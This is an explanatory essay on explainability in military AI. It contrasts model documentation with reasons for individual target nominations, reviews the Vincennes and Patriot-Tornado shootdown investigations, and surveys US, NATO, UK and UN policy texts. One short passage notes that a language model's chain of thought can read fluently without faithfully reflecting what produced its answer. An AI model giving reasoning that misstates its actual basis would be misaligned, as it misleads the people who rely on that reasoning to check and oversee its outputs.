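# Explainability in military AI: model documentation and reasons for individual decisions

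## What model documentation says, and what a reason for one decision is

In the debate about military artificial intelligence (AI), a system is explainable if someone can give a legible reason for its individual outputs. A legible reason is an account of why the system produced an output that a responsible person can understand, check against evidence and dispute. Official texts often use "explainability" more loosely. They also refer to "traceability", which means that people can follow a system through records, but they differ on whether those records cover its development or its decisions. Developers usually describe an AI model as a whole, in model documentation that covers its training data, intended use, test methods, error rates and known limits.

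A target nomination is a proposal that a particular object or person be considered for attack. For example, software might mark a building in a town as a probable weapons depot. The officer who receives the nomination may want to know how good the system is in general and why it named this building. Model documentation helps with the first question but contains nothing about the building.

### From intelligence to strike

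The software in this example is a decision-support system, which analyses information and makes recommendations while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two and condenses published military doctrine into a cycle of four phases. First, commanders set the goals. Staff then identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack. Next, units find the target and strike it. Finally, analysts assess the damage. In practice, the phases overlap and loop back to earlier ones.

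Autonomous weapons act only while units carry out the mission, but decision-support systems can work in almost every phase, and armed forces reportedly already use them to nominate and rank targets. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas a false nomination by a decision-support system does harm only when a person believes it and acts on it. Some systems fit both categories. The American Patriot air-defence missile, for example, has a manual mode in which the operator engages the target and an auto-fire mode in which the system does.

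US commanders stress the human role. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). The value of such a decision depends on what information the human has and how long they have to review it. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the monitoring group Airwars built with the AI Now Institute, illustrates the pressure with a fictional attack. A phone enters a watched area, software translates a text message from it, and a decision-support system matches the phone to a man and scores his likely membership of the opposing army at seven out of ten, which meets the threshold. The system has logged the evidence behind the score (social media posts, contacts, calls, camera sightings), and the analyst has three minutes to review it. The analyst skips part of it and confirms.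 The screen showed the material for a legible reason, but the analyst lacked the time to dispute it.

### What a model card and a datasheet contain

The best-known form of model documentation is the model card, which *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed as a standard document of one to two pages. Its nine sections cover basic details (such as the model's version and type), intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The section on factors is the closest to military concerns because it includes instruments and environment. A face detector may do worse with another camera or in poor light, just as a target-recognition model may with another sensor or in dust. Methods for interpreting the model appear only among the optional additional details.

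Two sample cards show that such a document describes a program in general rather than explaining its individual decisions. One, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, shows that many of the older men whom the program classed as smiling were not. A reader learns to distrust the program's results for older men, but not which photographs it got wrong. The other card, for a program that rates how toxic a comment is, includes the warning "Not intended to make judgments about specific individuals".

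A datasheet documents a dataset, as a model card documents a model. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) set out seven groups of questions, covering a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and labelling, suitable uses, distribution and maintenance. They state that datasheets are not meant for tracking provenance, meaning where a piece of data came from, when someone last checked it and who changed it. A datasheet also normally describes only the data used to train or test a model, which would exclude the footage of one building that arrives long after.

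Published model cards contain less than the proposals call for. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten published cards with AI ethics guidelines. All ten explained the quality of data, training or results, but developers largely overlooked explainability. Better cards would help buyers and testers, but they would still describe a model and not give the reasons for its individual decisions.

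### Two hundred nominations in one week

An invented example shows how much a reader can learn from a good model card. The developers of a target-recognition system report a precision of 90%, which means that 90% of its nominations were correct in testing. In one week the system produces 200 nominations. If conditions match those of the test, about 20 of them should be wrong. If the errors are also independent of one another, the number would vary by chance between 12 and 28 in about 95% of such weeks.

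Based on this figure, a commander may require a second source for every nomination or bar the system from certain tasks. But the card doesn't show which 20 nominations are wrong, or why the system made nomination number 137, the building in the town.

More detailed documentation gives better estimates, but they still describe groups of nominations. Suppose that 150 of the nominations are in open country, where precision is 94%, and 50 are in towns, where it is 78%. That makes 9 errors in open country and 11 in towns, still 20 in total. Number 137 is in a town, so the chance that it is correct drops from 90% to 78%. This is a useful warning, but it applies equally to the other 49 buildings in towns.

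For the 90% precision to hold, the week must also closely resemble the test. Gebru and colleagues warn that a model is unlikely to perform well where its use does not match its training or evaluation data. Even if the model's error rates stay the same, precision can fall when a smaller share of the buildings are military. Say the test covered 200 military and 2,000 civilian buildings, and the system flagged 90% of the military ones and 1% of the civilian ones. It made 180 correct nominations and 20 wrong ones, so its precision was 90%. In a district with 2,000 civilian buildings and only 50 military ones, the same error rates produce 45 correct nominations and 20 wrong ones, and precision falls to 69%.

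### What a legible reason contains

Accountability in such cases depends on the single outcome. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) offers a workable test: an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input decided or influenced the output. To do that, it must answer at least one of three questions. What were the main factors in the decision? Would changing one of them have changed the decision? Did a particular factor make the difference between this decision and another?

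For number 137, such a reason might read as follows (the details are again invented). The system gave the building a score of 0.83, above the threshold of 0.80 that the unit had set for nomination. Drone footage of lorries arriving at night and a database entry listing the building as a depot contributed most to the score. Without the entry, the score would have been 0.61. An analyst last checked the entry four years ago. The system did not nominate a building two streets away that had similar traffic but no entry.

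The officer can now check the entry. If it is out of date, the case for the nomination fails, even if the model's precision is 90% or 99%.

Such reasons are hard to obtain from a neural network, the kind of model behind most modern image recognition and all large language models. A network turns its input into numbers, then multiplies and adds them through many layers to produce a score or a word. Its parameters, the numbers it multiplies by, can run into the billions. No programmer wrote them as rules. Training adjusted them together, a little at a time, until the outputs fitted the examples. Usually no single parameter stands for "lorry" or "depot", since its effect depends on the input and on all the others. An engineer could print every parameter and repeat every multiplication, and still have no reason that the officer could dispute. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) contrasts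 this opacity with older programmed automation, whose logic was transparent to the people who ran it.

When researchers cannot read a model's workings directly, they compute post-hoc explanations, which are derived after the model has produced its output. Such an explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, but it can sound plausible without being faithful. The same is true of a language model's chain of thought, the intermediate text that the model writes before its final answer. It looks like a reason for the answer, but its fluency is not evidence that it is faithful.

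### Four accounts of the same nomination

Much confusion in this field comes from using "documentation" or "explanation" for four different things.

| Account | What it should establish | For nomination 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | How the model performs in general, and for which uses | 90% precision in the test, 78% in towns |
| Decision record | What went in, what came out, what people saw and what they did | The footage and the database entry, the software version, the score, the officer's screen, the approval |
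| Explanation of the computation | Which inputs produced the score | 0.61 without the entry |
| Human justification | Why it was right to act | The commander's findings about the building, the people near it and the applicable rules |

Medicine has a well-developed example of a decision record. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) write that model cards and datasheets "do not record how a model is used after deployment", and they propose a log entry for every call to a medical model. An entry has nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model version, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, internal artifacts such as confidence scores, the outputs, the outcomes and the users' feedback. The model field includes a reference to the model's card, so the record incorporates the documentation. In an intensive care unit in Bern, these logs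 exposed a fault that staff could not see at the bedside. The model predicted lower risk the more time had passed since a patient's last laboratory measurement, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours.

With a record of this sort, investigators can reconstruct how an output, and the human decision based on it, came about. One method is replay, in which they run the same software on the same stored inputs and check whether they get the same output. This requires more than the input file; *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) lists the model version, the exact input, the state of preprocessing, the inference parameters, the confidence estimate, the decision rule and the resulting action. A successful replay confirms what the system did, but to learn why, investigators need further tests, such as removing the database entry and running the model again.

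In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) holds that a sufficient record must be true and must let a reader explain a decision, see the limits of what it establishes, re-derive it or see why that is impossible, and challenge it. Brandes tested an automatic check of a record format on synthetic records. The check caught every missing required field but accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were all empty. No check of the record alone can detect a lie entered in the correct format.

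The distinction between explaining and justifying a decision is less settled. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a justification gives the reasons a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats the explanation as part of the justification. In targeting, whether a commander needs the software's explanation to justify a decision depends on what other evidence the commander had. If a patrol independently saw weapons going into building 137, the commander can justify treating it as a depot even though the software relied on an outdated entry. If the software's nomination was the only evidence, the justification is no better than the software's grounds, and somebody has to know what those were. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the score does not show that an attack was right.

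### Who needs which account

Mark Bovens, a public-administration scholar whose definition Brandes adopts, describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. The people connected to a strike have different roles in that relationship.

Operators need the reason for an output while they can still reject it, and enough of the model card to recognize situations the system can't handle reliably. A proposal for the Brazilian armed forces, *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), requires every recommendation to come with a justification that the human can trace to the data sources. There is some evidence that this helps. A study whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) found that explainable-AI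 features promoted more thoughtful evaluation of algorithmic recommendations. More thoughtful evaluation isn't necessarily more accurate, though, and three minutes would leave little time for it.

Commanders use model documentation to decide whether to deploy a system and for what purpose. When they approve an attack, they need reasons for that particular attack, because they are the ones who must justify it. Investigators start with the record of the decision, but they also need the model documentation, because a wrong target nomination may be an isolated error or one of many similar errors in the same town. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) likewise calls for records that support review of both individual decisions and the whole process.

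Victims and their families most need the justification for the attack and enough of the record to contest it. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that affected people might use model cards to pursue remedies. A card could show that an army used a system outside its intended purpose, but not why the army bombed a particular house.

A court needs the justification and the means to test it. It matters when the justification was written because, as Brandes points out, a reader cannot tell a reason written later from a rationalisation. The court tests the justification against the law of armed conflict, in particular three of its rules. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilian objects or at civilians who take no direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive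 in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to take feasible steps to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other two rules.

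## How investigators reconstructed the USS Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

Unlike neural networks, older military systems ran mostly on rules that people can read. With those rules and a record of the inputs, an investigator can work out why the system produced a particular output. Two mistaken shootdowns show how much investigators can reconstruct. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with about 290 people on board, over the Persian Gulf. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both of its crew.

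### What the Vincennes recorded and what its crew reported

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Aegis tracked aircraft but could not identify their type, so the crew had to. One clue came from the aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers an electronic query with a code. This identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment has several modes, including Mode II, which is military, and Mode III, which airliners use and military aircraft can also use.

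Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airfield, at 06:47 Greenwich Mean Time, 27 minutes behind schedule. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. An operator labelled the new track "unknown, assumed enemy". Under a standing order, every track that originated in Iran received this label, so it gave no information about this particular aircraft. Within minutes the crew also identified the track as an Iranian F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key about seven minutes after take-off and about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat.

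Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, could check the crew's account against data that Aegis had recorded. Analysts at a naval laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, extracted the aircraft's position, height, speed and transponder code, second by second, from the magnetic tapes. They also recovered which buttons most console operators had pressed and what values those operators' read-outs had shown. Investigators then combined these data with testimony, logs and recorded radio traffic in a single timeline.

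The Vincennes sent its written report more than nine hours after the attack. The report differs on every important point from the Aegis data for the minute of the launch.

| | Aegis data | The ship's report |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Over 12,000 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |

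A decision record made up only of the crew's reports would have preserved these errors, which had already reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first described an aircraft diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet outside its usual air corridor. The aircraft was actually climbing inside the corridor. Without the tapes, investigators would have had to weigh the Vincennes crew's account against that of sailors on USS Sides, a frigate about 18 nautical miles away, who saw the aircraft climb.

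The data also suggested where the false military code came from. The ship's identification supervisor read transponder codes on a separate indicator, which picked up replies only from a chosen distance that an operator had to shift by hand. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the indicator was still picking up replies from around the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the Mode II code, and layers of air over the Gulf that day carried radio signals unusually far. Nobody could verify which aircraft had sent the signal. Aegis itself never attached a Mode II code to Flight 655.

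The altitude error is harder to explain. The captain received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then, in the 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, a petty officer serving as tactical information coordinator reported that the airliner was descending. The coordinator's own read-out would have shown it climbing. Between 06:49 and 06:52, other operators had already radioed warnings to the aircraft that gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000.

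Fogarty offered several explanations. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is already convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. Alternatively, the coordinator may have called out only the range, which others took for altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers on his screen. The tapes do not show which explanation is right. Fogarty's list of the voice circuits the ship recorded does not include the internal circuit the coordinator used, so the evidence for what he said comes from people's memories.

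Those memories were unreliable even where they contained a correct number. One air controller recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet as the missiles struck. According to the tapes, the airliner passed through that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, while it was falling into the sea.

Analysts also could not extract data from the part of Aegis that served the captain and his two senior advisers, so they could not reconstruct what the captain, who made the decision, did at his console. They could reconstruct what junior operators did. The recording was detailed enough to show one operator requesting a guidance radar for the missiles more than 20 times while an officer kept pressing the wrong button when prompted to select a weapon.

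### How the Patriot battery took a Tornado for a missile

Software made the identification in the Patriot battery, a task people had done aboard the Vincennes. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a public summary of the RAF board of inquiry, outlines the rule the software used. The Patriot computer classified an object as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, if its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply, met stored criteria. These criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The summary omits the speeds, heights and angles involved, so outside readers can understand the rule but cannot reproduce the classification.

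The Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Its transponder did not respond to the battery's queries. The board concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had successfully tested Mode 4, the encrypted mode, before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder had responded to any query during the mission.

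The battery could send queries in Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although loading the codes would not have helped if the power failure had silenced the aircraft's whole transponder.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their radar screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they knew little about the other aircraft around them.

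The board came close to giving a legible reason, because it named the main factors in the classification and said what would have changed it. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification, and the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had held their fire. The board also thought the rule should have been much narrower and based on the weapons that Iraq was known to have. As with the 50 military buildings among 2,000 civilian ones, a broad rule does badly when few of the objects in view are real threats.

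The evidence behind this account is less clear than in the Vincennes case. The board had the Tornado's accident data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses, and the US Army shared information from its own investigations. The summary mentions no recording from the Patriot battery. It states that the battery's Mode 4 equipment worked throughout, but not how the board knew. A reader cannot tell whether the board used the battery's own data or compared the aircraft's flight path with the criteria.

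The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, the board's summary describes three incidents. Patriot batteries shot down the Tornado and an American fighter, killing three people, and mistakenly tracked a second American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so by that count two of the 11 targets they destroyed were friendly aircraft.

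SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board found three main weaknesses: too much autonomy for the Patriot systems, poor combat identification, and a failure to combine data from Patriot radars and other sensors. The board wanted operators to have a greater role in choosing targets. The Tornado case shows that this is not always enough on its own, because the people who launched that missile had only a minute to decide, had little outside information, and had been trained to trust the classification.

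### What the rules and recordings could establish

The two reconstructions drew on different kinds of evidence, and each kind had its limits.

| Evidence | Iran Air 655 | RAF Tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Design documents alone | The large shared screens could not show altitude, and the code indicator did not follow a selected aircraft | The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad, and a missing IFF reply helped an aircraft to meet them |
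| Recorded data | The airliner climbed throughout and sent only a Mode III code, and operators' read-outs showed the climb | The aircraft's flight path as it began the descent that met the criteria |
| Neither | Why the coordinator reported a descent, and how much weight the captain gave it | Whether anyone in the battery doubted the classification |

Design documents could have shown that such mistakes were possible, but investigators needed data from the day of each shootdown to establish which ones had happened. That data let them propose specific changes that an average accuracy figure for either system would not have pointed to. Fogarty recommended that the US Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the code indicator follow the selected aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command asked for a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and for an IFF check with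 a controller after each take-off.

But readable rules did not prevent the errors. The Aegis consoles showed the correct altitude while the coordinator called out a wrong one, and Fogarty judged that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system alone. The Patriot crew relied on their system, which was wrong. The people responsible for Patriot already knew about the danger. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Defense Science Board as calling the problem "not exactly a surprise" and being puzzled that it had never led to "a robust fix".

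### Who answered for the deaths

Senior officers had good data on the Vincennes but still disagreed about what had caused the decision. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". He criticised the captain's air-warfare adviser for passing it on when a glance at the read-out in front of him would have shown the opposite. Crowe thought this one report was unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at the true altitude could also have attacked. Rogers testified that it was one piece of information among many. The tapes could show that the report was false, but not how much it had influenced Rogers.

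Before the investigation, suspicion centred on Aegis. When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* noted that the blame fell on the sailors instead. Officially, however, Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by any US Navy personnel, and held that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly close to a battle. Crowe assigned Iran the principal responsibility.

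According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, the Pentagon cleared Rogers and his crew but faulted one officer, Commander Lustig, for not adequately verifying the information he gave the captain. Crist's review had reported an administrative censure of one crew member. In a memo attached to Fogarty's report, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci instructed Crist to withdraw the censure.

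The Tornado's crew were Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Ministry of Defence stated that the Americans who shot them down had complied with their rules of engagement, and its summary reports no action against them. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The board listed eight contributory factors without ranking them. They involved several organisations and included the Patriot software, the US Army's training, the RAF's own transponder and the planning of air routes. The board also made 12 recommendations, which the ministry said it was carrying out.

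## What military AI policies require to be documented or explained

Fogarty could check the Vincennes crew's account because Aegis recorded data, although no policy on explainability required it to. Since 2020 governments have written such policies for military AI. Most require or encourage armed forces to document how developers build and test a system. Of the five main texts, only the British one mentions a system's outputs, and none requires a reason for each output.

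### American, NATO and British principles

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development processes and its operational methods, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". It mainly concerns the development process rather than tracing an output back to its causes, although "operational methods" extends it to how units use a system. A program can satisfy the principle without storing any of the system's target nominations.

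NATO's first AI strategy, adopted in October 2021, lists "explainability and traceability" among its six principles. This principle requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with the help of review procedures and validation by NATO or its members. It applies to the application as a whole. The word "appropriately" leaves open who must understand the application and how well, so reading a good model card might give an officer enough understanding to meet the requirement. When NATO revised the strategy in July 2024, it kept the principles and planned an alliance-wide network for testing and validation. The revision set no goals for explainability, as the law professor Scott Sullivan notes in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024).

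The British rules go further. Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), turns principles from a 2022 policy into instructions for the Ministry of Defence. Under the principle of "understanding", relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI-enabled systems "and their outputs", and designers must build in the means to make this possible. An officer who received nomination 137, the invented building in the town, could cite this principle when asking why the system had picked it. But the ministry conceded in the 2022 policy that some machine learning is hard to explain fully, and accepted an audit of either the system or its outputs, to a level that satisfies the people formally accountable. If an audit of the system satisfies them, the officer may never learn why the building was picked.

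### The Political Declaration and its missing word

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a non-binding text that the United States and several other countries adopted in November 2023. States that endorse it should ensure that their relevant personnel can audit the methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation used to build military AI. They should also train users to understand a system's capabilities and limitations and not to trust it too readily. The Declaration does not mention explainability.

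Auditors of the software behind nomination 137 could learn where the training images came from, who labelled them and how the developers tested the model. But they would not need to examine the database entry that raised the building's score from 0.61 to 0.83, because it played no part in development. Sullivan objects that the Declaration covers only the parts that go into a model, not the model itself.

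The Declaration gives no reason for omitting explainability. Its list of things to audit repeats the American principle of 2020 almost word for word, and that principle did not list explainability either, so the drafters may just have reused the Defense Department's existing language. Sullivan conjectures that the decline in interest in explainability since 2021 has broader causes, namely the rush to develop generative AI and a belief among researchers that better-performing models are harder to explain.

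There is a reasonable case for leaving explainability out of the Declaration. A state that promised to explain every output of a neural network would have to rely on post-hoc explanations, which may not be faithful. It can keep a promise of auditable documentation, and an auditor can check whether it has. But this argument does not apply to decision records, because a state can store the inputs, software version and output of each nomination without knowing how the network works. The Declaration does not commit states to keeping these records either.

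| Text | What it requires or recommends | Object |
|---|---|---|
| US "traceable" principle (2020) | Personnel understand the technology, its development and its operational methods | Mainly the development process |
| NATO strategy (2021) | Applications are appropriately understandable and transparent | The model or application |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Personnel can audit methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation | The development process |
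| NATO revision (2024) | The principle of 2021 stays, with no goals for explainability | The model or application |
| UK JSP 936 (2024) | Relevant people appropriately understand systems and their outputs | The model and, in general terms, its outputs |

### What the Responsible AI Toolkit has a team write down

Principles leave program staff to decide what to document. To help them, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office released the Responsible AI Toolkit, which is voluntary, in November 2023. Its core is an assessment with six activities, whose initials spell SHIELD. The right-hand column below gives invented entries for the system that nominated building 137.

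| Activity | What the team works out and documents | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Set foundations | The laws, policies and principles that apply, and the problems the team foresees | Out-of-date database entries may mislead the system |
| Hone operationalizations | How to measure whether the system meets those requirements | A test on buildings whose entries are more than two years old |
| Improve and innovate | What the team does to reduce the problems | Old entries now count for less in the score |
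| Evaluate status | Whether the system now meets the requirements | Precision is 78% in towns |
| Log for traceability | The history of the team's work and choices | Who approved the link to the database, and when |
| Detect via continuous monitoring | Whether performance gets worse in use | Wrong nominations in the district have doubled since March |

None of these entries explains why the system nominated building 137. The entry under "set foundations" comes close because it identifies the weakness that produced the nomination, but it would apply to any building with an old database entry. The entry under "log for traceability" preserves the product's history rather than a record of individual decisions. That history would help an investigator find out who connected the database and whether anyone had warned against it.

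A team that monitors a model for falling precision has to collect its outputs and find out which ones were correct. If the team keeps each output together with its inputs, it will also have most of a decision record. The logs from the intensive care unit in Bern were used both to monitor the model and to examine single cases. Weekly totals alone would not let the team examine an individual output such as number 137.

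A team could also use the toolkit to make a system give reasons that operators can understand. The team might list "operators cannot see why the system nominates a building" among the problems it foresees, set a test for that problem, and add a display of the main factors behind each score. The team decides whether to do this, because the process lets it choose which concerns matter for its product.

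### American rules in late 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote the strategy's slogan "speed wins" and its claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Neither passage sets a rule about documentation, but a program manager who takes them seriously will want to spend less time on it.

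Weeks earlier, Congress had asked for more documentation in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets defense policy. The act requires a team of senior technology officials to write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the framework must cover performance standards, development documentation, testing procedures, compliance with ethical principles, methods of assessment and validation, and security. Every item concerns a model or the process that produced it. Development documentation would show how the developers built the targeting system, and validation would produce figures such as its 90% precision. Compliance with ethical principles presumably includes the "traceable" principle, with the limits described above. Congress did not set a minimum level of performance or require records of individual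 outputs.

The team has until 1 June 2027 to finish the framework, and the department has until 1 January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and systems used purely for research or testing are excluded. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems, in the most consequential uses, may have only a few users. For example, a targeting program used by 200 trained analysts would not count as major, regardless of how many buildings it nominated as targets.

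Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues cite, explains that this does not require manual control, so a human may assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. The January 2023 edition calls for technologies and data sources that are auditable and "explainable" by relevant personnel. This means personnel must be able to explain the technology, not a particular engagement. Because the directive governs weapon systems, it would generally not cover a separate decision-support system.

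Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before units use it. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need. Under the fiscal 2026 act, the department must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any waiver, in an unclassified document that describes the weapon and gives the reason for the waiver and the waiver's expected duration.

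In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year after that. The memorandum also gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise procurement so that they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Both chambers of Congress have put their own requirements for autonomous-weapons policy into drafts of the next authorization act.

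### The Red Cross proposal and the UN text

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This rule would be stricter than the policies discussed so far, which cover how armed forces develop or document a system, because it would make such weapons illegal.

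The ICRC's test still concerns a weapon's effects in general, requiring a commander to know in advance what kinds of targets it will strike and under what conditions. Conventional software can pass this test and still make terrible mistakes. An engineer who knew the Patriot's stored criteria could have explained that a descending aircraft with a silent transponder might meet them, but the explanation would have made the Tornado's crew safer only if someone had acted on it.

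States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons regarded as indiscriminate or needlessly harmful. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on elements of a possible agreement. The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers only systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Any requirements it might contain about explanations would therefore not apply to decision-support systems such as the one behind nomination 137.

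The December text would prohibit the use of a weapon whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. This resembles the ICRC's rule but omits the duty to explain. The text also recommends understandable interfaces and realistic testing. It would oblige states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations, but does not specify what records investigators would use. It does not require predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that some participants regretted the absence of previously agreed language on the first three. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wanted all four restored, arguing that nobody can adequately understand a weapon's effects without them.

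According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a draft of July 2026 restored all four, requiring them for the operation and functioning of autonomous weapons. The ICRC regarded this paragraph of the draft, together with the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects, as a way to put the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks into practice.

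### How the four terms disappeared again

Delegates argued over the paragraph at the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Spain called predictability, explainability and traceability cornerstones of compliance with the law, and Mexico and Peru also supported the terms. Australia pointed out that the terms have separate technical meanings and wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" before them, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript.

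The British delegate gave the fullest account of "traceable". She took it to mean that people can reconstruct the life cycle, the history of the data and the decision logic behind an AI system's outputs, rather than trace a weapon back to an accountable person. She found this so close to explainability that she proposed using only the word "explainability", and she wanted a system's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use. Her reading is broader than the American principle supports, so two close allies with similar vocabulary could expect different records for the same weapon.

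Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, suggested removing the labels and incorporating their substance throughout the text. It thought other paragraphs already covered most of predictability, reliability and explainability. For traceability, it proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, so that they could describe and review how a weapon had functioned. This proposal would have helped an investigator more than any other that week, because it called for stored evidence of what a weapon had done.

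On 3 September the chair presented a revised draft that kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable" but dropped "explainable", nearly the reverse of what Britain had proposed. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, he amended the paragraph because some delegations objected that its terms were not agreed under the law of armed conflict and had no shared interpretation. He had also cut the paragraph on investigations to its essentials to avoid interfering in states' internal affairs.

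The objection about meaning has some force, because even supporters used the words differently, but states could have answered it by defining them. Nottingham University offered definitions the same afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript. It defined traceability as recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour, which amounts to a decision record. It defined explainability as understanding the inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. Chile and Stop Killer Robots also protested the loss of explainability, though Chile was ready to accept the draft.

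The final version dropped the other three terms too. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that it contains no reference to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, or to design and development. The organisation names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions, but does not say that either was responsible for removing these four terms. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes both countries as supporting national guidelines rather than binding international rules. The final text still affirms that compliance with international law requires human judgement and control.

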